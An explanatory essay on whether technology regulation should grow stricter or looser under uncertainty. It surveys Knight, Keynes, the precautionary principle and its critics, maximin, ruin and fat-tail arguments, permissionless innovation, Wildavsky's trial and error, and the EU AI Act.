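# Should Regulation Get Stricter or Looser as Uncertainty About a Technology Grows?

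## What uncertainty, stringency and burden of proof mean

Governments often have to decide how to treat a new technology before anyone knows how much harm it will do. The developers of a new chemical, laboratory technique or kind of software can usually describe the benefits they expect, but they can seldom reliably estimate the chance that it will injure people or damage the environment. Regulators still have to choose, since leaving a technology alone is also a choice. Scholars, officials and companies have argued for decades over whether this uncertainty should make regulation stricter or looser.

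One view is that rules should tighten as uncertainty grows. The best-known version is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form would hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Advocates of permissionless innovation take the opposite view and would let people build and sell new things by default, using the law to deal with harms once they appear. A third group wants government to gather evidence and avoid any commitment it could not later undo, whether to a ban or to unrestricted use. Four cases bear on this debate: the guidelines for early experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms; the American pause on funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease; the regulation of nanomaterials, which are engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre; and the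 early law of the internet, which left online companies mostly free to experiment. Legislators now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

The American economist Frank Knight made the debate's main distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Under risk, someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. An insurer can then pool thousands of houses and charge each owner a fixed premium in place of an uncertain loss. This method fails under uncertainty in Knight's sense because the case is too nearly unique for anyone to assemble such a group. Knight drew the distinction to explain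 profit, which he attributed to uncertainty that nobody can measure. The distinction suits new technologies well because there is no group of earlier introductions to count.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated uncertainty as something closer to a scale. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately uncertain. At the far end he put the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know."

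Bounded uncertainty lies between the ends of that scale. People know a range for the probability but not where in the range it falls. The idea has roots in Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921), in which he held that many probabilities have no numerical value. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that people can use such probabilities to deal with uncertainty as if they had intervals instead of single figures.

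A regulator can sometimes decide on a rule knowing only a range for the probability of harm. Suppose a rule costs 5 and would fully prevent a harm of 80. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the harm has more than a 6.25% chance of happening (5 divided by 80). If experts agree only that the chance is between 10% and 30%, the rule prevents an expected harm of between 8 and 24, so the regulator can adopt it without a more precise estimate. If the range is 1% to 30%, the expected harm is between 0.8 and 24, which could be less or more than the cost, so the range is not enough to decide.

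Under deep uncertainty, also known as Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but can assign no probabilities to them, or only a wide range. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, uses the term more broadly, to include cases where experts or stakeholders cannot agree on how to model a system or how to value what might happen. People can disagree about values even when they accept the same odds, so it is clearer to treat such disputes separately from uncertainty.

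Some theorists deny that any uncertainty is beyond probability. The statistician L. J. Savage and the economist Milton Friedman held that we can always treat people as if they assigned probabilities, since anyone who takes or refuses a bet has in effect put odds on it. Knight had already conceded part of this, writing that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds and feels toward them as toward any other odds. But odds inferred from a choice need not match anything in the world, and a regulator needs more than a private hunch to justify a ban to the people it hurts.

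Ignorance is deeper still, because people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone weigh them. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, which seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that they were damaging the ozone layer. Official assessors had not formally listed ozone loss as a possible risk, rather than listing it and setting its probability too low, although dissenters had given early warnings.

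Precise figures can also hide how little anyone knows. Stirling compared 63 studies of what different energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment. Many gave tiny margins of error or none. Yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and a reader could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A regulator who had read only one of those studies would have believed the problem was one of risk.

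### Why more uncertain does not mean more dangerous

Two technologies can have the same expected harm but different uncertainty. If one will certainly do a harm of 8, and another has a 10% chance of doing a harm of 80 and otherwise does none, both have an expected harm of 8. But the second has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 24, while the first has no spread. A regulator who looks only at expected harm will treat the two alike.

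Both of these are still cases of risk, because the probabilities are known. Now suppose the chance of the harm of 80 is known only to be between 2% and 18%. The expected harm is then between 1.6 and 14.4. Uncertainty has grown, but the middle of the range is still 8, and the change does not make the technology worse. Next, suppose research narrows the range to between 16% and 18%. Much of the uncertainty has gone, but the technology now looks much more dangerous. Keynes made this general point in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 treatise. He argued that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds "weight", the amount of relevant knowledge on which the probability rests.

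Pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. The same article puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor fire at roughly 35 early deaths, with about 4,000 more projected from cancer. The danger from reactor accidents is much more uncertain, because they are rare and result from chains of failure that engineers struggle to model, but on these figures coal is more lethal. This does not mean that strict rules for reactors were a waste, since the good safety record of nuclear power elsewhere comes from plants with several layers of safeguards and close supervision.

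A government can reasonably look only at averages when it can recover from its losses, because good and bad luck tend to cancel over thousands of decisions. Knight wrote that sensible people consider a gamble together with all the others they will face, except when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. A country that can absorb a loss of 80 can therefore go by the average, but if 80 stands for a loss it could not recover from, there are no later gains to make up for it.

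The dispute is therefore over what should count besides the average. Some would give most weight to the worst case. Giving it all the weight means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Others care more about whether anyone could reverse the harm, or about the benefits people forgo while they wait. It also matters whether there is anything left to learn. Further study of the certain harm of 8 would gain nothing, but with the 10% chance of 80, a study that could show in advance whether the harm would occur might be very valuable.

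### What makes a rule strict

Stringency has at least five parts, which can change independently. Scope is the range of activities and people that a rule covers. Timing is whether the rule applies before research begins, before a product goes on sale, or only after somebody has been hurt. The default is what happens when nobody has shown that the technology is safe or harmful. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be to change that default. Ease of reversal is how readily officials can lift or change the rule once they know more. It counts toward stringency because a rule that nobody can repeal keeps restricting people after the reason for it has gone.

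Drug regulation is strict in some of these ways and not in others. A company may not sell a new drug until it has persuaded a regulator, with clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective. The rule applies early, defaults to "no" and sets a high standard of proof, but its scope is narrow and regulators can withdraw an approval. A six-month moratorium on a whole field of research is nearly the reverse, with a very wide scope and a short duration, so two people who agree that rules should be stricter may still want quite different rules.

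The burden of proof overlaps with several of these parts. The phrase covers three burdens: supplying the evidence, persuading the decision-maker, and losing if the evidence is inconclusive. These can fall on different parties. A law may require a manufacturer to hand over its test results but still require the regulator to prove danger before it can act. The third burden sets the default outcome, so it alone decides many cases when evidence is thin.

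A regulator can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful ban blocks a technology that is in fact safe, and a wrongful approval lets through one that is harmful. Suppose that of 100 new technologies 90 are safe and 10 harmful, and that a test passes 80% of the safe ones and 20% of the harmful ones. On average, four possible rules would then produce these errors:

| Rule | Wrongful bans | Wrongful approvals |
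|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 10 |
| Require one pass | 18 | 2 |
| Require two independent passes | 32.4 | 0.4 |
| Require one pass on a better test (95% of safe and 5% of harmful technologies pass) | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Requiring one passed test instead of none prevents 8 wrongful approvals but adds 18 wrongful bans. That is worthwhile if a harmful technology does more than 2.25 times as much damage as a safe one does good. Requiring a second pass prevents only 1.6 more wrongful approvals and adds 14.4 more bans, so the ratio has to exceed 9. With a fixed body of evidence, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but the better test reduces both.

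Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows the share of harmful technologies, the accuracy of the test or the ratio of damage to benefit, so this calculation cannot be done. People instead judge which error institutions are more likely to make. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. Lobbying is therefore likely to favour wrongful approval. On the other hand, people hurt by a wrongful ban, such as patients who would have taken a drug that never reached them, usually do not know they have lost anything, so they do not complain.

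### Collingridge's dilemma

As governments learn more about a technology, they tend to lose the power to act on what they know. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him. Effects show up only when people use a technology at scale, and by then factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and its owners and customers will resist a change.

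Regulators have since done better than the bleakest reading of this would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they have done best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, when engineers could build precaution into equipment and routines, and when the danger came from scientific research rather than widely used products. Car exhaust is an example of familiar harm. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards, which worked because the damage built up gradually. It would not have worked against a sudden or irreversible collapse. Regulators have struggled more with harms that arise in newly discovered ways, harms that depend on how people and societies respond, and technologies whose uses are broad and hard to define. By these criteria, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research should be among the more manageable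 cases and the internet among the harder ones. Where nanomaterials fall depends on whether very small particles injure the body in ways that toxicologists do not already understand.

Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should impose strict controls early. He used "control cost" for the expense of correcting a mistaken decision, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and heavy fixed investment, including nuclear power. Critics have objected that he treated technology and society as too separate. Genus and Stirling add that he never said how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

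Both sides of the argument over stringency can use Collingridge's dilemma. People who fear entrenchment will stress how hard it is to control a technology late, and will want rules while they are still easy to impose. People who fear blind rule-making will reply that early regulators cannot know what to aim at. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer, a critic of early regulation, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the complaint that technology outruns law, with an implicit case for pre-emptive control. The dilemma alone cannot settle the matter, because rules can become entrenched too. A company that has paid to comply with a licensing scheme has a reason to keep it in place against newcomers. If early rules prove as hard to remove as mature technologies, acting early loses much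 of its advantage.

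## The view that rules should tighten as uncertainty grows

Supporters of precaution object to how existing rules treat ignorance. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They concluded that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt. If a product later proved harmful, the people it had hurt had the difficult job of proving that it was responsible. The group wanted governments and companies to act on warnings instead of waiting for proof.

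### Weak and strong wording

Governments had already accepted a milder version of the idea. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a state may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The governments that adopted the declaration asked each state to apply this principle only according to its capabilities. The principle does not require anyone to restrict an activity because the science is uncertain, and states may still delay measures for other reasons, including expense.

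The Wingspread group, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), went further. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), participants agreed that precautionary measures should be taken when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They did not limit this to serious harm or cost-effective measures, and they put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

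Two years later the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a procedure in which officials first identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle applies only if that evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Even then, officials may decide to do nothing, fund research or just inform the public. Any restriction should be proportionate and consistent with the treatment of similar cases, and officials should revise it as the science develops. It should not aim at zero risk, although the Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

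| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) | Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers it | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Potentially dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Precautionary measures | A political decision, which may be to do nothing |
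| Place of costs | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Officials compare costs and benefits, but give health more weight |
| Who must supply proof | Not mentioned | The proponent | The proponent, where the law requires prior approval; otherwise case by case |

The weak form of the principle, which Rio represents, holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures. Only the strong form, which treats uncertainty as itself a reason to restrict, implies that rules should tighten as uncertainty grows. The Wingspread wording has that effect mainly because it puts the burden of proof on companies. The less anyone knows about a technology, the harder it is for a company to show that it is safe, and the more often regulators will refuse approval.

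Critics attack both forms. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the Rio wording a truism, because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective action against a serious threat. The logic is fair, but governments do sometimes demand proof before they act, and their opponents can cite the Rio text against them. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, objects that the strong form is incoherent. The usual argument for this is that regulation can also do harm. A ban on a modified crop might protect an ecosystem but deprive poor people of cheap food, so a principle that forbids every uncertain harm forbids both the crop and the ban.

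"Weak" and "strong" are also rough labels. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary practices are too diverse to rank on a single scale of strength. The Commission's text supports this, since it is stricter than Rio about weighing health against money but looser than Wingspread about proof. People who want a rule that has some force but doesn't contradict itself usually reserve it for catastrophes, and there are three main arguments for doing so.

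### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin would be a foolish guide to ordinary life, since almost anything one does could end in a fatal accident. In his theory of justice, the philosopher John Rawls defended it only for situations where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could face hardly acceptable outcomes under the other options. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner adopted these conditions as a test of when governments should take precautions.

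Gardiner gives the example of a choice between option A, which will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B, which will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours B. So would nearly everyone, because the extra $50 is not worth an unknown chance of being shot. This answer depends on the odds being unknown, the extra gain mattering little, and the worst outcome of A being unacceptable. You might well take A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, and you might also take it if the prize were a drug you needed to stay alive. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, as otherwise anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster. He thought climate change met the test, because nobody could give reliable odds for its worst effects and the cost of stabilising emissions,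 though large, was manageable for the world economy.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in some circumstances, but in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already favour removing the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation even at low odds. Maximin therefore changes the decision only where extreme harm is unusually likely for its size or where nobody can state its odds. Sunstein later defended this limited role against four objections.

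The weakest objection is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. But real precautions usually require much larger sacrifices. Rapid cuts in emissions would probably raise energy prices and poverty, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income. Rawls's condition about caring little for the gains therefore fails in most disputes that reach a government, and defenders of maximin need a reason to follow it when doing so means giving up a lot.

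Another objection, which economists made against Rawls, is that only a person with infinite risk aversion would use maximin, since anyone else would accept some small risk for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that calling a risk small assigns it a probability, while maximin is meant for cases where no probabilities can be assigned. The objection does succeed if officials know that the chance of disaster lies between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%. They don't know the exact probability, but they know it is low, and maximin would make them ignore that.

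The third objection, from Friedman and Savage, is that no uncertainty is beyond probability. Sunstein answers that one could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, which would not show that the actual odds are known. If someone invites you to draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in an unknown mixture, no one can tell from your decision to play how many are blue.

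The strongest objection is that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often estimate a probability from past frequencies, and when they can't, they can usually give a range, such as 1% to 5%. Sunstein largely concedes this but replies that exceptions occur, and that the early stage of a pandemic or of a new technology may be one.

Even in those cases, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst outcome is and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that a technology's best result is a gain of $2 billion a year, its worst is a loss of $10 million, and the odds of both are unknown. Maximin would ban it, even though a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss. Sunstein also warns that some technologies might produce "miracles", his word for extremely large gains of low or unknown probability, which he treats as the mirror image of worst cases. A society that spent heavily on every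 unquantifiable catastrophe might also have nothing left for dangers with a 90% chance of happening.

Another weakness of maximin is that it gives little help when a technology might prevent disasters as well as cause them. If the technology could produce a vaccine against a future plague, the worst case under a ban includes that plague, so both allowing and banning the technology could end in catastrophe. Some economic models use a less extreme version of the rule, in which people dislike unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) and give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest.

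### Repeated exposure to ruin

The argument from maximin concerns one choice at a time. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, consider what happens when a society keeps taking the same kind of gamble. They are concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler's bankruptcy or the extinction of a species.

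Suppose each technology in a series carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin. The chance of surviving n of them is 0.9999 to the power n, so the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 technologies, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. A person could reasonably accept each risk on its own, and the total chance of ruin would still approach certainty as the technologies accumulated.

An average can look good even when ruin is likely. In a game that increases a player's fortune by 1% with probability 0.9999 and otherwise takes all of it, the expected result of every round is a gain, so a player who goes by averages will never stop. After 10,000 rounds the expected fortune is astronomical, because the 37% who survive are so rich, but the other 63% have nothing. A society is like a single player in that it can't draw on the winnings of luckier ones.

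Taleb and colleagues conclude that policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They add that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI reason similarly.

Both steps can be challenged. The combined risk approaches certainty only if the risk from each new technology does not shrink as people learn. If it halved each time, starting from one in ten thousand, the combined risk would never exceed two in ten thousand. Treating ruin as infinite harm also makes decisions difficult, because refusing a technology can carry some chance of ruin too. A country that gives up a vaccine or a hardier crop might be unable to stop a later plague or famine. If both options have infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot rank them. The obvious remedy is to compare how likely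 ruin is under each, but this requires the probabilities that the argument was meant to avoid.

The most direct case for tightening rules as uncertainty grows comes from the same article. Suppose a technology has an expected gain of 2, and a loss of 10 would mean ruin. If the possible results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the chance of ruin is about one in a billion. With the same average but a standard deviation of 3, it is about one in 32,000, and with 4 it is about one in 740. Taleb and colleagues infer that people who distrust climate models should want more caution about emissions, because doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes. The inference requires that the average outcome be better than ruin. If experts already expected ruin, wider uncertainty would improve the odds of escaping it.

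"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)," a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and others, limits the principle to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. It accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local damage, including damage from small-scale nuclear power, whose dangers are well studied and do not spread worldwide. It would place severe limits on genetically modified crops, because they can crossbreed with wild plants and farmers grow them over huge areas. Many readers will find that pairing odd, and Cass Sunstein has since remarked that nuclear power and genetically modified crops both look badly out of date as examples in arguments for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The mathematics of ruin does not show which technologies can cause ruin, and the disagreement over crops was about whether they can.

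### Fat tails and the expected loss

The American economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in 2009 without relying on repetition. Writing about climate change, he kept the ordinary method of multiplying losses by their probabilities and asked what happens to the sum when extreme losses remain fairly likely. Statisticians say that a distribution of losses like this has a fat tail.

The table shows how much losses of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 each add to the expected loss. The smallest loss has a one-in-ten chance, and the three cases are that the chance falls a hundredfold, tenfold or fivefold with each step up in loss.

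| Size of loss | Chance falls 100-fold | Chance falls 10-fold | Chance falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 1.111 | 4 | 15 |

In the first column, the small losses make up most of the total, and an analyst can safely ignore the rest. In the last column, the rarest loss contributes more than the other three together. Adding a loss of 100,000 would raise the last column's total from 15 to 31, and if losses had no upper limit, the total would grow forever.

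Weitzman also argued that ignorance itself fattens the tail. With few observations, analysts have little evidence for estimating either the typical outcome or how widely outcomes vary. If they allow for the chance that the true spread is much larger than their estimate, they will assign extreme results a much higher probability than a single bell curve would. More data would make the tail thinner. On this account, a poorly understood technology calls for stricter rules than a well understood one with the same typical harm.

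The weak point of this argument is that humanity has a finite amount to lose, so the sum has to stop at some upper limit, and the result depends on that limit. In the fivefold column, the expected loss is 7 if the largest possible loss is 1,000, and 31 if it is 100,000. A precaution that costs 10 is therefore worthwhile under the higher limit but not the lower one, and nobody can observe the true limit. Weitzman faced this problem too, since he had to cap what a society would pay to avoid extinction in order to get a finite figure.

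Benefits may have fat tails as well. If the gains followed the same pattern as the losses, the expected gain would grow just as fast, and the table alone would support neither side. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a ruined society cannot benefit from later gains. That is a good reply when the loss is extinction, but a much weaker one when people recover from the loss, however large.

### Whether the principle is incoherent

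In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements on choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) explains the proof and then argues against it. Peterson sought a version of the principle so mild that every supporter would accept it. Under this version, if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause a fatal outcome, one should prefer the safer act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is so unlikely that it can be ignored.

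Peterson combined the precautionary principle with three conditions. First, one should never prefer one act to another if it turns out no better whatever happens. Second, preferences should form a consistent ranking of all the options. Third, a better chance of a good ordinary result must be able to make up for some increase in the chance of a fatal one. He showed that the principle and the three conditions cannot all be true, and he blamed the principle because the conditions seemed reasonable.

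The central conflict appears in a choice between two hypothetical pesticides. Each might improve crops, leave them unchanged or kill 1,000 people a year. The first has a 1% chance of causing the deaths and a 20% chance of improving crops. The second has a 2% chance of causing the deaths and a 90% chance of improving crops. If doubling the risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", the precautionary rule forbids the second pesticide, however much it would improve crops. Anyone who thinks some improvement in the harvest could justify the extra risk has to reject the rule.

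Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof assumes people can list the possible outcomes, whereas many supporters of precaution think it matters most when people cannot, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. He also thinks that the trade-off condition assumes what the proof is meant to show, because the point of the precautionary principle is that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for some outcomes.

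His remaining objection concerns Peterson's version of the principle, which compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose that a repair team must stop a leak at a nuclear plant. Method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 15% chance. Method X kills them in eight different situations with a chance of about 5% each. Peterson's rule compares 15% with 5% and recommends X, although X is fatal 40% of the time. No sensible supporter of precaution would agree. (The percentages are only for illustration, as the original example uses rough comparisons of likelihood.)

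In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017) disagreed in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Later work has favoured Peterson on the mathematics. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves a similar result without requiring people to compare every pair of probabilities or values. He needs only one pair of options in which the act with the notably higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. His version also covers only acts with a single catastrophic outcome, so the leak example is not a counterexample to it. A supporter of the principle can still avoid the result by denying that any such pair exists, but must then hold that no ordinary benefit could ever justify a notable increase in catastrophic risk.

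Stefánsson shows that softening the rule creates other problems. Suppose an official ignores increases in catastrophic risk of one percentage point or less. She may accept a small benefit for each step from a 1% risk to 2%, 3% and then 4%, yet refuse a direct move from 1% to 4%, which makes her preferences circular. Suppose instead that she ignores any risk below 1%. She will approve two products that each carry a 0.6% risk, though she would have refused them as a package. To avoid this, she would have to judge every product she will ever see at once, which is impossible. Agencies that approve products one by one already have this problem, and this is how small risks of ruin accumulate.

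Stefánsson does not claim to have refuted every form of precaution. His results do not apply to complete ignorance, where nobody can even compare likelihoods, though he thinks such cases almost never occur. They also do not apply to the precautionary principle when it is used to choose a decision method or as a standard for what to believe about safety.

### The form that survives

An absolute rule against uncertain harm fails in the face of these objections, since it would forbid restrictions as well as technologies and allows no trade-offs. The Rio wording avoids them but gives little guidance. A narrower principle remains defensible for harms that are credible, severe and hard to reverse, provided that officials weigh ordinary costs and benefits first and then use precaution to choose among the remaining options. Stewart explores a two-stage procedure of this kind. The first stage keeps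 every option that would be best on at least one of the probabilities the evidence allows. A more cautious rule, such as maximin, can then choose between them.

The rule in the earlier example costs 5 and would prevent a harm of 80, so it is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above 6.25%. If the evidence puts that chance between 1% and 4%, the rule is never worth its cost, and the first stage removes it. If the range widens to between 1% and 30%, the rule is worth its cost on some estimates but not on others. Both options then reach the second stage, where maximin selects the rule because the worst outcome is a loss of 5 with it and 80 without it. In this case, greater uncertainty leads to stricter regulation without forbidding every trade-off.

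The Commission's text comes closest to this among the three, since officials examine the evidence and the costs before choosing a measure and then keep it under review. But the procedure does not always favour strictness. Suppose the rule in the example will probably cost 5 but has a 0% to 5% chance of costing 100, perhaps because it would block a badly needed medicine. Each option is still best on some estimates, so both reach the second stage. The worst case is now a loss of 100 with the rule and 80 without it, so maximin rejects the rule. Uncertainty about the cost of regulation therefore favours looser rules, even though uncertainty about the technology favours stricter ones.

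## The view that rules should loosen as uncertainty grows

Advocates of looser rules think that the benefits lost to regulation are usually more uncertain than the harm the technology might do, because nobody can list them for a technology that nobody has used yet. They add that people find out how a technology fails mainly by using it, so a ban also keeps regulators from learning about its risks. They would let people try the technology and would prepare to repair any damage.

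### Innovation as the default

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made the best-known case for permissionless innovation. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he wrote that the law should generally allow an innovation until someone proves it harmful. Engineers improve a design by finding out what goes wrong with it, so a law that forbids trials also keeps them from learning how to improve it. Thierer would rely on lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection and "soft law", meaning standards and guidelines that courts don't enforce. His main example of success is the early internet, which the United States regulated lightly.

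Thierer accepts the strictest controls for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He thinks autonomous weapons pass this test, some police uses of profiling algorithms may, and most AI does not. But he wants critics to prove a risk through formal analysis of costs and benefits, which nobody can do under deep uncertainty. His exception therefore works well for dangers that people already understand, such as weapons, and poorly for unfamiliar ones. In September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Many people who want such a ban think superintelligence could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, so they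 could accept Thierer's exception but disagree with him about what it covers.

The philosopher Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as a rival to the precautionary principle, following a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted technological progress. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under the principle, officials should consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable. If the activity also has benefits, they should give less weight to harms that people could adapt to. They should deal with proven threats to health before hypothetical ones, and judge natural and man-made dangers by the same standard. More also wanted every decision to include a trigger for officials to revisit it later.

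More's principle is nearly the opposite of the Wingspread statement. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of a serious harm lies between 1% and 30%. Under Wingspread, regulators restrict the technology because the developer cannot show that it is safe. Under More's principle, the technology goes ahead because the regulator cannot show that the harm is significantly probable. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the burden of proof falls on different sides.

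Max More claimed that a precautionary society would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. All three turned out well, but asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons also reached the market under permissive rules. Even X-rays injured and killed some early operators before anyone set exposure limits. People did learn to use X-rays safely, which supports trial and error, but the record also raises the question of who should bear the harm while people learn.

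### Safety through trial and error

Thierer and More mostly defend progress, but the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks is the way to become safe. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) rejected the demand that a technology come with a guarantee before anyone tries it. The steam engine would never have met that demand. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find and remove their faults, so fewer trials leave more faults in place.

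Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing dangers before they occur, from resilience, recovering from them afterwards. He wanted both. In energy, he would have guarded against only the most likely or most dangerous failures and relied on a variety of energy sources to cope with the rest. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. He feared that trying to prevent every conceivable accident would make energy so expensive that small producers dropped out, and that the few large organisations left would react to surprises slowly and all in the same way.

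Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to the sociologist James Short's review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, prevention may do more harm than good, and society should rely more on resilience. Uncertainty weakens the first condition and often the second, so for Wildavsky a less understood technology calls for fewer advance controls.

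A ban on a familiar product can also lead people to use something worse. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thinkers, describes Wildavsky's example of chemicals and drugs that are very slightly toxic but have long records of use. If regulators ban them, manufacturers may switch to less-studied substitutes. This problem arises because regulators ask for less evidence about the substitute than about the original. Testing both to the same standard would solve it without lifting the ban.

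Wildavsky also held that a system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as companies do in a market. Short points out that this works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a thousand. If a shared flaw means they always fail together, the chance is one in ten. A society can learn from one boiler explosion, but if the same fault made all its boilers explode at once, it would learn too late to prevent the damage.

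Short also objected that Wildavsky compared total benefits with total harms but paid little attention to who received which, which matters to people who suffer from others' errors. Wildavsky had argued for trial and error partly on the grounds that society kept getting safer even as new hazards appeared. Short replied that many of these hazards were old but newly discovered, and that public health monitoring had helped lower death rates. Governments might never have set up that monitoring if they had been as inactive as Wildavsky preferred. Longer lives are therefore weak evidence for trial and error over regulation, because the societies that grew safer were doing both.

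### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

People who regulate a technology before they understand it may guard against the wrong danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this criticism of the European Union's AI Act in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). The law sorts AI applications by the risk officials expect from them and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. The institute argues that this approach came from an earlier kind of AI, which found patterns in large datasets, and suits language models badly. The same language model can draft a recipe or give medical advice, so its maker cannot place it in a single category. The institute would prefer separate rules for particular uses.

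The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the complaint is largely fair when applied to that first draft. But the law was still easy to change because it was unfinished, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models before passing it in 2024.

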